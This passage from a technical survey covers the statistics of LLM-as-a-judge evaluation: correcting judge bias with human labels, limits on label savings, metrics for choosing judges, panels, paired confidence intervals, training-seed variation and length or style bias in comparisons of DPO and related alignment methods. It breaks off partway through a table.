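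All these checks need labels for both models, so sharing them no longer saves much labelling. Fiedler suggests that developers could share labels once they have shown that a judge is stable across a set of models. That may work for small updates to one model, but a new model with a different writing style would need a new check. For differences caused by style or length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for, say, short and long responses, correcting each group's score and then averaging. This only helps with causes the developer has thought of.

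When labels for both models are available, PPI++ with separate labels is the best general choice among these methods. Fiedler adds that a report should state which correction it used, how many labels it used and whether the models shared them, and should make weaker claims when J is low.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what any correction of this kind can achieve. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Even with unlimited free verdicts, the value of each human label rises by a factor of at most:

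1 / (1 − ρ²)

For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, at a true rate of 66.7%, ρ² is 0.38 and the factor is 1.6, so people would have to label 200 responses instead of about 320 for the same precision. PPI++ achieves this reduction, and no unbiased method that uses randomly chosen labels can do better.

The main theorem concerns models at least as good as their judge. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's responses are good, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels.

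Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. If the judge passes every answer, its grades provide no information and the factor is 1. If it fails five correct answers and passes five incorrect ones, the factor is 1.25. If it fails all ten incorrect answers but also ten correct ones, the factor is 1.8. In all three cases, most of the judge's 90% accuracy comes from the model being right so often.

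The theorem's condition usually doesn't hold for win rates near 50%, because most judges are right more than half the time, but the formula still applies. If a judge is equally accurate whichever response is better, 80% agreement with people gives a factor of 1.6, 85% gives about 2, and 95% gives 5.3. A judge with about 80% agreement, like GPT-4 in 2023, saves only a little over a third of the labels.

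The limit also explains part of what Lee and colleagues found. Their condition for the Rogan–Gladen correction to be more precise than human labels alone is equivalent to ρ² > 0.5. Combined with the limit, this means that if the labels are chosen at random and the judge is no more accurate than the graded model, the correction is never more precise than the human labels alone. PPI++ can still help, but by at most a factor of two.

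Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for real judges on the knowledge test MMLU and on MT-Bench. It stayed below 2 except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and on MMLU it was often well below 2. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts consistently raised the factor, but it remained below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are now old, but the proof does not depend on them.

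Without human labels, a judge that is weaker than the models it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 two-choice questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 10 more. The judge marks those extra correct answers as errors, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, although B is the better model.

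This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to grade a new frontier model with an older one. The older model can reduce the number of human labels, but the developer should still plan for at least half as many as a purely human evaluation would need. As models improve, judges have to become more accurate to stay useful. If a model is right 98% of the time, a judge with an error rate of 2% or more cannot reduce the number of human labels by more than half.

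The limit is less severe when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Dorner and colleagues show that the factor can be as high as 8 if the judge makes a quarter as many errors as the model it grades. A strong judge can also still easily grade the cheaper, weaker models that many applications use.

Another way around the limit is to choose which cases people label instead of picking them at random. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) applies this to comparing two versions of one model. If both versions give the same answer, a human label can't change the difference between their scores, so people only need to label the cases where the answers differ. If that happens on 10% of prompts, they need about a tenth as many labels. The method works best for classifications and short answers, because longer answers are rarely identical.

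A judge can then point people to the disagreements most likely to reveal a decline in quality. For the interval to be valid, the developer must decide whether to request each label before seeing it, and every disagreement must have some minimum chance of selection. A biased judge then wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the interval. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) similarly extends PPI to rankings in which earlier human preferences determine which two models people compare next. Most earlier PPI methods for evaluating models assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on those preferences, so their intervals may not be valid in this setting.

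## Choosing between judges

The human labels used to correct a judge's score can also help a developer choose between judges. The best choice depends on what the developer wants to do with the verdicts, and it may not be the judge that agrees with people most often or the one with the highest confidence.

Suppose a developer has 100 responses from each of two models, X and Y, and people would pass 60 of X's and 66 of Y's. Three judges grade all 200 responses, and the third judge belongs to the same model family as X.

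| Judge | Errors on X | Errors on Y | Passes reported, X and Y | Agreement with people | Average confidence, X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable but lenient | Passes 12 bad | Passes 12 bad | 72 and 78 | 88% | 85% and 85% |
| Noisy but unbiased | Passes 10 bad, fails 10 good | Passes 10 bad, fails 10 good | 60 and 66 on average | 80% | 75% and 75% |
| Favours its own family | Passes 8 bad | Passes 1 bad, fails 7 good | 68 and 60 | 92% | 98% and 80% |

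The noisy judge is best for grading one model. A single run of it typically misses the true pass rate by about 4 points, but these errors average out over repeated runs. The stable judge's estimate is 12 points too high every time.

The stable judge is best for ranking the two models, because its leniency adds the same 12 points to both scores. The noisy judge reverses the order in about one run in eight if its errors are independent. The third judge always puts the worse model first.

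The third judge is best for filtering single responses because it makes the fewest errors, but its confidence doesn't help with the filtering. It is right on 92% of both models' responses, so a 90% confidence threshold would mostly discard verdicts on Y without making the accepted ones more accurate. A developer who chose a judge by agreement or confidence would pick this one for all three jobs and get the ranking backwards.

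### Agreement, kappa and balanced accuracy

Another weakness of raw agreement is that it depends on how common each label is. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which break a rule. The table adds a judge that never flags anything. The kappas are calculated from the published counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
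| Violations flagged, out of 83 | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| Acceptable responses flagged, out of 917 | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0 |

By raw agreement, the useless judge wins. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept its own rate of flagging:

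kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This exposes the useless judge but still ranks B above A. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks A first. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J, and it does not change with the share of violations in the labelled set. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy because a higher J preserves more of the gap between two models.

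But J leaves out noise. Judge A flags 19.6% of all responses and B flags 11.6%, and a rate closer to 50% varies more from sample to sample. What matters for detecting a difference between models is the size of the gap relative to that noise, which is proportional to:

J / √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of responses the judge flags. The ratio is 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B, so the two judges are about equally good at comparing models with violation rates near 8%.

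In the paper's second example, one judge has a J of 0.225 and flags 7% of responses. The other has a J of 0.20 and flags 4%, with no false alarms. Collot and colleagues call the first judge better, but its ratio of J to the standard deviation of its flags is 0.88, compared with 1.02 for the second, so it would need about a third more responses to detect the same difference. When failures are rare, it makes sense to calculate this ratio as well as J.

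The paper also reports 100,000 simulations that used each measure to pick one of three judges to rank five models. Balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for raw agreement and 61.7% for F1. However, the simulations drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, which makes about half the judges worse than chance. Balanced accuracy's advantage is probably smaller among judges a developer would seriously consider.

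None of these measures detects favouritism if the developer pools the models. In the opening example, the judge that reverses the ranking has the highest balanced accuracy, 0.91, against 0.84 for the stable judge and 0.79 for the noisy one. To rank models, the developer has to compare sensitivity and specificity model by model, as in the ΔJ check on shared labels.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

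An agreement figure doesn't show whether the judge is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with individual people. The test needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, measure how closely that person and the judge each match the remaining annotators.
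3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because human labels cost more, and test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the result.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

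Suppose that on 100 items the judge is closer on 15, the person is closer on 20 and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 80% and the person's is 85%. An allowance of 10 points puts the judge ahead by 5, but the standard error is about 6 points, so the judge doesn't win. With only 100 items, it would have to do about as well as the person to win.

To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues average each judge's share over all the annotators. This average is the probability that the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator, and it distinguishes between judges that beat the same number of annotators by different margins.

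They tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination passed. But with up to 24 combinations per dataset, one may pass by luck, and the correction in step 5 accounts only for comparing a judge with several annotators, not for trying several judges.

The original test works best when the same people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) doesn't require this. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks that agreement among the labels doesn't get significantly worse. About 100 items were often enough. The judges passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

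To pass either test, a judge has to do as well as one more annotator of the same kind. If the annotators miss subtle errors, a judge can pass while missing them too. Passing also doesn't show that the judge treats all models equally, so it is better evidence for using the judge to label data than to rank models.

### Separating inconsistency from bias

Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, use a simple model to separate run-to-run noise from a judge's stable preferences. They assume that a judge has an underlying verdict on each comparison and that noise flips it with probability q. If the underlying verdict matches the human preference with probability a, the observed accuracy p is:

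p = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

Solving for a gives the accuracy the judge would have without the noise:

a = (p − q) / (1 − 2q)

Suppose a judge picks the response people prefer in 70% of comparisons, and q is 10%. Without noise, its accuracy would be (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 75%. It would still be wrong on the other 25%, however often the developer repeated the comparisons.

To measure position bias, Wei and colleagues apply the correction separately to comparisons where the human-preferred response comes first and those where it comes second. If the observed accuracies are 78% and 62%, the corrected ones are 85% and 65%. The position bias is the difference between the corrected accuracies, 20 points rather than the observed 16, because random flips reduce the observed difference. They measure length bias in the same way, as accuracy when people preferred the longer response minus accuracy when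 people preferred the shorter one. A positive value means that the judge favours length more than people do.

The paper's method of estimating q mistakenly uses the rate at which two runs disagree. Under the model, that rate is 2q(1 − q), almost twice q when q is small. In the example, two runs would disagree 18% of the time, and putting 18% into the formula would give an accuracy of 81% instead of 75%. At the low temperature of the main tests, GPT-4o's runs disagreed about 3–4% of the time, so the mistake changes GPT-4o's results very little. It matters more for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose runs disagreed up to 9% of the time with one of the prompts.

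The assumption that every verdict is equally likely to flip is also doubtful, since most flips come from a minority of close comparisons, where a flip reduces accuracy only slightly. Under that assumption, when Wei and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 0.7, the extra disagreement should have lowered its accuracy by about 2 points. Its accuracy fell by 0.8 points on one dataset and rose by 0.4 on the other. The correction therefore probably overstates how accurate a judge would be without noise.

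### Choosing the model and the prompt together

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo on two datasets with human preferences. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF contains replies in conversations with an assistant. They used 1,000 comparisons from each dataset and presented each pair in both orders.

They took eight prompts for TL;DR and ten for HH-RLHF from papers that had used LLM judges to compare alignment methods, and removed the option to declare a tie. One prompt came from the paper that introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on human preferences without a separate reward model. They counted each pairing of a model and a prompt as a separate judge, which gave 24 judges for TL;DR and 30 for HH-RLHF.

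The table shows some of the results. "Right in both orders" means the judge picked the human-preferred response both times, and "right in one order" counts only one of the two verdicts, chosen at random. The biases are in percentage points, and a positive position bias favours the first response. Apart from the DPO prompt, each prompt is named after the first author of its source paper.

| Dataset | Judge and prompt | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Position bias | Length bias |
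|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | GPT-4o, DPO | 66.7% | 73.7% | +2.2 | +19.7 |
| TL;DR | GPT-4o-mini, DPO | 63.1% | 70.1% | −6.0 | +16.2 |
| TL;DR | GPT-4o-mini, Zheng | 51.6% | 66.7% | +28.0 | +54.4 |
| TL;DR | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Guo | 56.6% | 67.5% | −4.7 | +17.4 |
| HH-RLHF | GPT-4o, Guo | 61.8% | 69.4% | −0.5 | +13.5 |
| HH-RLHF | GPT-4o, Xu | 61.0% | 70.2% | +8.6 | +2.9 |
| HH-RLHF | GPT-4o-mini, Guo | 60.2% | 68.1% | −2.8 | +29.4 |
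| HH-RLHF | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zeng | 53.6% | 65.4% | +1.3 | +53.1 |

The prompt could matter more than the model. On TL;DR, switching GPT-4o-mini from the DPO prompt to the Zheng prompt lowered its accuracy by 11.5 points, while replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o raised accuracy by only 3.6 points. Several judges chose correctly in both orders of the summaries less than 20% of the time. Telling a judge to ignore position didn't reliably remove its position bias. GPT-4o still favoured the first summary by 10.8 points under one prompt that explicitly included this instruction.

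Every judge was right in both orders less than 70% of the time, which Wei and colleagues call mediocre. But random guessing would score 25% on this measure, not 50%, and the paper doesn't report how often people agree with each other on these comparisons. Judges with less position bias were also more accurate, partly because the measure counts any verdict that changes with the order as an error.

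The two GPT-4o results on HH-RLHF show why it is useful to measure accuracy and bias separately. The Guo prompt was 0.8 points more accurate in both orders, well within the variation between samples. The Xu prompt had much less length bias, 2.9 points compared with 13.5 for the Guo prompt. The Xu prompt therefore seems the better choice for comparing a model that writes long replies with one that writes short ones. Its position bias is larger, but a developer can offset that by running both orders.

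### The same score from different verdicts

Two set-ups can also give a model the same score but differ on which of its responses are better. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare fixed responses from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0. Eight sets of instructions covered every combination of three choices: whether the criteria were the usual ones or put accuracy first, whether the judge reasoned before its verdict or gave only a label, and whether the task was described as coding assistance. Yorke ran each set at least twice at temperature zero.

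The table compares three of the variations with the usual instructions. An outcome is a win, tie or loss after averaging both orders.

| Instructions | Change in score | Outcomes that differ from the usual set-up | Outcomes that change on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | – | – | 21.2% |
| With task description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% |

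Putting accuracy first changed more than a quarter of the outcomes, but most of those changes were run-to-run noise, and changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out in the score. In an earlier test, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge moved the score by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes. Either judge would do for comparing the two models being evaluated, but the choice matters a great deal when producing preference labels for training.

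A developer who wanted the most repeatable verdicts would choose the label-only instructions. But those instructions also raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the judge may have become more repeatable partly by distinguishing less between the responses. Yorke had no human labels, so the study can't show which set-up was more accurate.

### What consistency can show without human labels

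*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* proposes a test called SAGE, which scores judges only by whether their verdicts are consistent with each other. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. One measure is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking.

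Judges were roughly three times as inconsistent in the hard version, where Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, as in the easy version, where six models of very different strength wrote them. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to keep their preferences consistent in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. When judges wrote their own rubric first, their verdicts depended on the order of the answers 16.1% less often.

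Consistency does not guarantee validity, since a stable bias need not lower either score. Wei and colleagues found that, with the DPO prompt at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini repeated its verdicts on TL;DR about 99% of the time and GPT-4o about 97%, yet GPT-4o was 3.4 points more accurate. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* treats consistency and alignment with people as separate dimensions.

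One argument for SAGE is that its scores track accuracy. Across 13 judges, its two measures had rank correlations of about 0.8 with results on LLMBar, a labelled test with deliberately misleading answers, and almost 0.9 with RewardBench 2. Inconsistency also limits accuracy, because when a verdict changes with the order of the answers, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. A judge that changes its verdict on 25% of pairs can't be right more than 87.5% of the time.

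Checking consistency is a good way to rule out judges but a poor way to pick one. Strong models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate than weak ones, so a correlation between consistency and accuracy across 13 varied judges doesn't help much in choosing between two similar ones. The estimate is also imprecise, since with only 13 judges a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

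People weren't very consistent either. On complex tasks, their verdicts on 33% of pairs changed with the order, which the paper cites as a sign that human labels may not be a reliable standard. Averaging reduces this kind of noise, so the inconsistency is a reason to collect several human labels per item rather than to do without them.

### Choosing judges by their pattern of confidence

Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *An Automatic and Cost-Efficient Peer-Review Framework for Language Generation Evaluation*, also select judges without human labels. Their method, Auto-PRE, admits judges to a panel using three tests:

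- **Consistency.** The judge must usually give the same verdict when the two answers swap places.
- **Confidence.** It must be more confident on easy comparisons than on hard ones. An easy pair might contain summaries by GPT-4 and the much weaker RWKV, and a hard pair summaries by GPT-4 and Claude.
- **Relevance.** It must recognize when a polished answer addresses a different question, such as one about Buddhism when the user asked about Christianity.

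The relevance test is a useful addition because it can catch a judge that is consistent but rewards polish. The confidence test is weaker because it checks only that a judge is more confident on easy pairs than on hard ones. A judge that is 99% confident on easy pairs and 98% on hard ones would pass despite being badly overconfident. A judge that favours its own model family might also pass because of that bias, since the easy pairs can compare a model from that family with one from outside it.

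The table gives the average accuracy on summaries, open-ended questions and dialogue, with 100 examples of each.

| Judge | Five-point scores | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 66.5% | 77.6% |
| Panel without selection | 70.4% | 74.5% |
| Panel selected with human labels | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Panel selected by Auto-PRE | 71.2% | 78.0% |

Auto-PRE needs no human labels, yet it chose judges about as well as selection that used them. But in pairwise comparison, its panel was only 0.4 points ahead of GPT-4, and the panel without selection was clearly worse than GPT-4. On a five-point scale, even the unselected panel did better than GPT-4, perhaps because averaging produces finer scores and fewer ties. The judges date from 2023, so the figures are better evidence about selection than about any current model.

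### When a panel helps

A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. If k judges are equally accurate, each has an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, then the error variance of their average is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

More judges shrink only the second term. The table shows the share of a single judge's error variance that remains.

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.78 |
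|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 85% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 82% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% | 78% |

The last column uses the correlation measured for the six small judges in the work on pooling distributions. At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth less than 1.3 independent judges, and three judges provide most of the possible gain.

The formula also assumes the judges are equally accurate, and adding a weaker judge can make the average worse. Averaging two judges with independent errors is better than using the better judge alone as long as the weaker judge's typical error is less than 73% larger. If their errors have a correlation of 0.78, the limit falls to 12%. This may be why the unselected panel did worse than GPT-4 in pairwise comparison.

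Real panels have had mixed results. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports consistency gains of up to 15%, but Calderon and colleagues found that ensembles brought no benefit comparable to giving a judge worked examples. The case for a panel is strongest when the task is to rank models and each judge favours its own family. Judges from several families can then offset one another's bias, as long as no family has more votes than the others. A panel doesn't remove biases that its judges share, so it makes sense to measure how correlated their errors are on labelled items before paying for several judges.

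### An interval for the difference between two judges

Two judges should grade the same labelled items, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose judge A alone is right on b items and judge B alone is right on c items, out of n. Then:

difference in accuracy = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If, out of 400 items, only judge A is right on 36 and only judge B is right on 20, A is 4 points more accurate. The standard error is 1.9 points, so the 95% interval is 0.4 to 7.6 points. If A's accuracy is 84% and B's is 80%, treating the results as independent would widen the interval to −1.3 to 9.3 points, which would wrongly suggest that the judges might be equally good.

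For balanced accuracy, kappa or a difference in bias, a bootstrap is easier. The developer draws n prompts at random from the labelled set, with repeats allowed, recalculates the difference between the judges, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. All the verdicts on one prompt, including both orders and any reruns, must stay together in each draw. Yorke used 20,000 draws to find that the label-only instructions lowered the score by 2.5 to 5.7 points.

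When a developer picks the best of many judges, the winner's measured accuracy is usually too high, partly because of luck. If 24 judges were equally accurate and each measured accuracy had an independent standard error of 2 points, the top one would appear almost 4 points better than it is, on average. The effect is smaller when the judges share items, but it doesn't disappear. The developer should therefore choose the judge using some of the labelled items and report its accuracy only on the rest.

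## Choosing between alignment methods on judged results

Developers often use LLM judges to compare alignment methods, the training procedures meant to make a model behave as people want. Two common ones are RLHF, which relies on a reward model's scores, and DPO, which learns directly from pairs of responses, one that people chose and one that they rejected. For each pair, DPO lowers this loss:

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)) ] )

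Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. SimPO, one of many DPO variants, drops the frozen copy and divides each response's log-probability by its length (Sun, 2026, *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*).

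To compare two methods, researchers usually train the same base model with each, have both models answer the prompts in a test such as AlpacaEval 2, and report how often each beats a fixed reference model. According to *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum et al., 2024), many papers report little else.

Suppose a DPO model wins 46% of 805 comparisons and an RLHF model wins 42%. The 4-point lead could come from the choice of prompts, random variation in training or the judge's preferences, and each needs a different check.

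### Comparing both models on the same prompts

At win rates near 50%, the scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so each win rate has a standard error of 0.5 / √805, or 1.8 points. This error includes the judge's run-to-run noise, which Ayyagari's results suggest is a small part of the total. If the models had answered different prompts, the standard error of the lead would be 2.5 points and its 95% interval would run from −0.9 to 8.9 points.

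But they answered the same prompts. Some prompts are easy for both models and some are hard for both, and this variation cancels if the developer subtracts one model's score from the other's on each prompt. Miller recommends computing the standard error from these differences. It also follows from the two separate standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores:

standard error of the lead = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B)

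With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, and the interval shrinks to between 0.5 and 7.5 points. The same verdicts now favour DPO. Readers can't calculate this interval from the two win rates alone, so Miller advises publishing the difference, its standard error and the correlation.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true lead has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is about 5 points here and would be 7 without pairing. If DPO's true lead were only 2 points, the test would detect it about one time in five. A measured lead has to be at least 3.5 points to be significant, so each of those detections would overstate the true lead by more than 70%.

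Detecting a 2-point lead with 80% power would take about 4,900 prompts. Collecting several responses to each prompt can also lower the smallest detectable difference. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers it from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller warns against setting the graded models' temperature to zero instead, because that can change their average score and can turn noise that repeated answers would average out into fixed differences between questions.

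### Related prompts and small tests

The standard error of 1.8 points assumes that the prompts are independent. If they came in 161 groups of five, such as five questions about each document, one model's advantage would probably be similar within a group. A standard correction from survey sampling, the design effect, multiplies the variance by:

1 + (prompts per group − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the models' differences on two prompts from the same group. If ρ is 0.2, the variance rises by 80% and the standard error becomes 2.4 points.

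Grouping can matter much more than that. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small model on 100 mathematics problems at a time. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary intervals stayed about as wide, so the share that contained the right score fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates, which is similar to using Miller's clustered standard errors, raised the share only to 85%, because ten groups are too few to show how much groups vary.

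Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software repositories, results from ten earlier systems predicted the effect of grouping on a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. These figures are for a single model's score, and in a comparison between models, part of the group effect cancels along with the rest of the difficulty the models share.

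Small tests need a different kind of interval. The usual one assumes that the average score follows a bell curve, which the central limit theorem justifies only when there are many independent scores. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran simulations in which the usual 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time on 100-question tests, and less often on smaller ones. For a single pass rate, they recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely. To compare two models on the same small test, they recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for both models answering the same questions, because the non-Bayesian intervals they tried missed the true difference too often. The usual interval is fine for 805 prompts with win rates near 50%.

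### Variation between training runs

So far, the interval describes two particular trained models, which is enough for a developer deciding which of them to release. A developer choosing a method for future models also needs to know how much the result varies with randomness in training. Changing the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training examples, produces a different model from the same method and data.

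Suppose the score of each method varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the lead is then:

√(1.8² + 1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.8 points

The interval now runs from −1.4 to 9.4 points, so DPO's lead is no longer significant. The table shows the expected effect of adding prompts or training runs.

| Prompts | Training runs per method | Standard error | Smallest lead detectable with 80% power |
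|---|---|---|---|
| 805 | 1 | 2.8 points | 7.7 points |
| 3,220 | 1 | 2.3 points | 6.4 points |
| 805 | 3 | 2.1 points | 6.0 points |
| 3,220 | 3 | 1.5 points | 4.2 points |

With one run per method, the standard error cannot fall below 2.1 points, no matter how many prompts are used. If the 1.5 points come from comparing the scores of real runs, the sum slightly overstates the total, because those scores already include some noise from sampled responses.

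The size of this variation differs widely between studies. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained language models on example answers to teach them to reason in Greek. They built several new training sets to improve accuracy before they tried changing only the seed. Three runs with different seeds scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a bigger spread than any difference they had been trying to explain. The standard deviation across runs was 4.4 points, while the standard error from sampling the 1,000 test items was about 1.7 points (reported as ±3.4). They calculated that detecting a 6.3-point difference with 90% power would take about 11 runs per method, and a 3.2-point difference about 40.

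At the other extreme, *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds, both for DPO and for a new variant. But three runs give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, an observed value of 4.4 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 28. The differences between the Greek results also look more like the effect of an occasional failed run than steady noise. Neither study is a good source for the variation in a judged win rate, so a developer should measure it on their own task.

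*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) shows a simple way to account for random variation in training. The researchers trained models with a new reinforcement-learning method and an existing one, using the same three seeds for both. The new method led by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, an average of 3.15 with a standard error of 0.35. With only three differences, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average instead of 1.96, so it runs from 1.64 to 4.65 points. This interval treats the 14 benchmarks as fixed, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from their choice of questions.

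The standard error that AlpacaEval reports can't replace such a test. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard errors of 1.50 points for its own method and 1.54 for SimPO, and treats the smaller one as a sign of more stable performance. But each figure measures variation between prompts for a single trained model, and it also changes with the win rate. The gap of 0.04 points is therefore not evidence of how stable either method is.

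### What happens to rankings when researchers retrain

Few comparisons of alignment methods repeat the training often enough to show whether a difference comes from the method or from chance. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each, and tested the resulting models on school mathematics problems. After a correction for multiple tests, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. ORPO scored highest, 4.1 points above DPO, but that difference was not significant.

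This is weaker evidence than it seems that the variants are equivalent. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so with five runs each and Li's correction, an equally noisy variant would have needed a lead of about 6 points to count as significant. The study can rule out large improvements on this task, but most published improvements are smaller than that.

The ranking also changed with model size. In a separate set of runs at 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO scored 38.7% and DPO 49.1%, but at 7 billion SimPO scored 85.8% and DPO 83.9%. SimPO's improvement relative to DPO between the two sizes is too large to be luck, but its 2-point lead at 7 billion could be. A software fault had made different seeds produce identical training runs, and after fixing it Li repeated the experiments only for the smaller models. In those repeats, DPO's standard deviation was 0.6 points at 1.5 billion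 parameters and 2.0 at 3 billion.

The gap between methods also depended on the task. Five methods' scores differed by up to 19.3 points on the school problems but by at most 0.54 points on harder competition problems. Li trained the models on school problems, so a large gap on one test may not extend to other uses.

### When the judge favours one method's style

Li checked answers against a key, so no judge was involved. When a judge determines win rates, a method can also gain by changing the style of its responses. Suppose the DPO model writes longer responses, and the judge's bias toward length adds 3 points to its win rate. If the judged results show a 4-point lead, human raters would find a lead of only 1 point. More DPO runs would probably produce the same style, so adding prompts and training runs would only make the developer more confident in the wrong lead. A larger bias could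 reverse the ranking, as it did in Fiedler's biology test.

Feuer and colleagues asked judges to rate responses overall and on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the models compared, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. This doesn't prove that style caused the overall score, because the judges gave all their ratings together and may have given high marks for style to responses they already preferred.

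In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers altered the responses of a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each response lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the responses in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. People might also dislike sarcastic answers, but the study includes no human ratings of the altered responses. The small penalty for false statements is more worrying, though the judge was a small model from 2024.

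Length is the easiest part of style to correct for. In Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the probability of a win depends on three terms:

probability of a win = σ( model term + length term + instruction term )

The length term grows with the difference in length between the two responses but levels off when the difference is large. The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities. This average estimates what the win rate would be if both models' responses were the same length.

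In a test of the length correction, telling GPT-4 to be either concise or detailed moved its ordinary win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, and its length-controlled win rate between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction removed most of the effect. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, because a detailed answer can be more useful. For the same reason, the correction may also remove part of a real improvement. It does not adjust for tone or formatting.

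The choice of measure can decide which method wins. The table compares DPO with SimPO, using results from *AlphaPO* (2025) and from Sun.

| Source and base model | Measure | DPO | SimPO |
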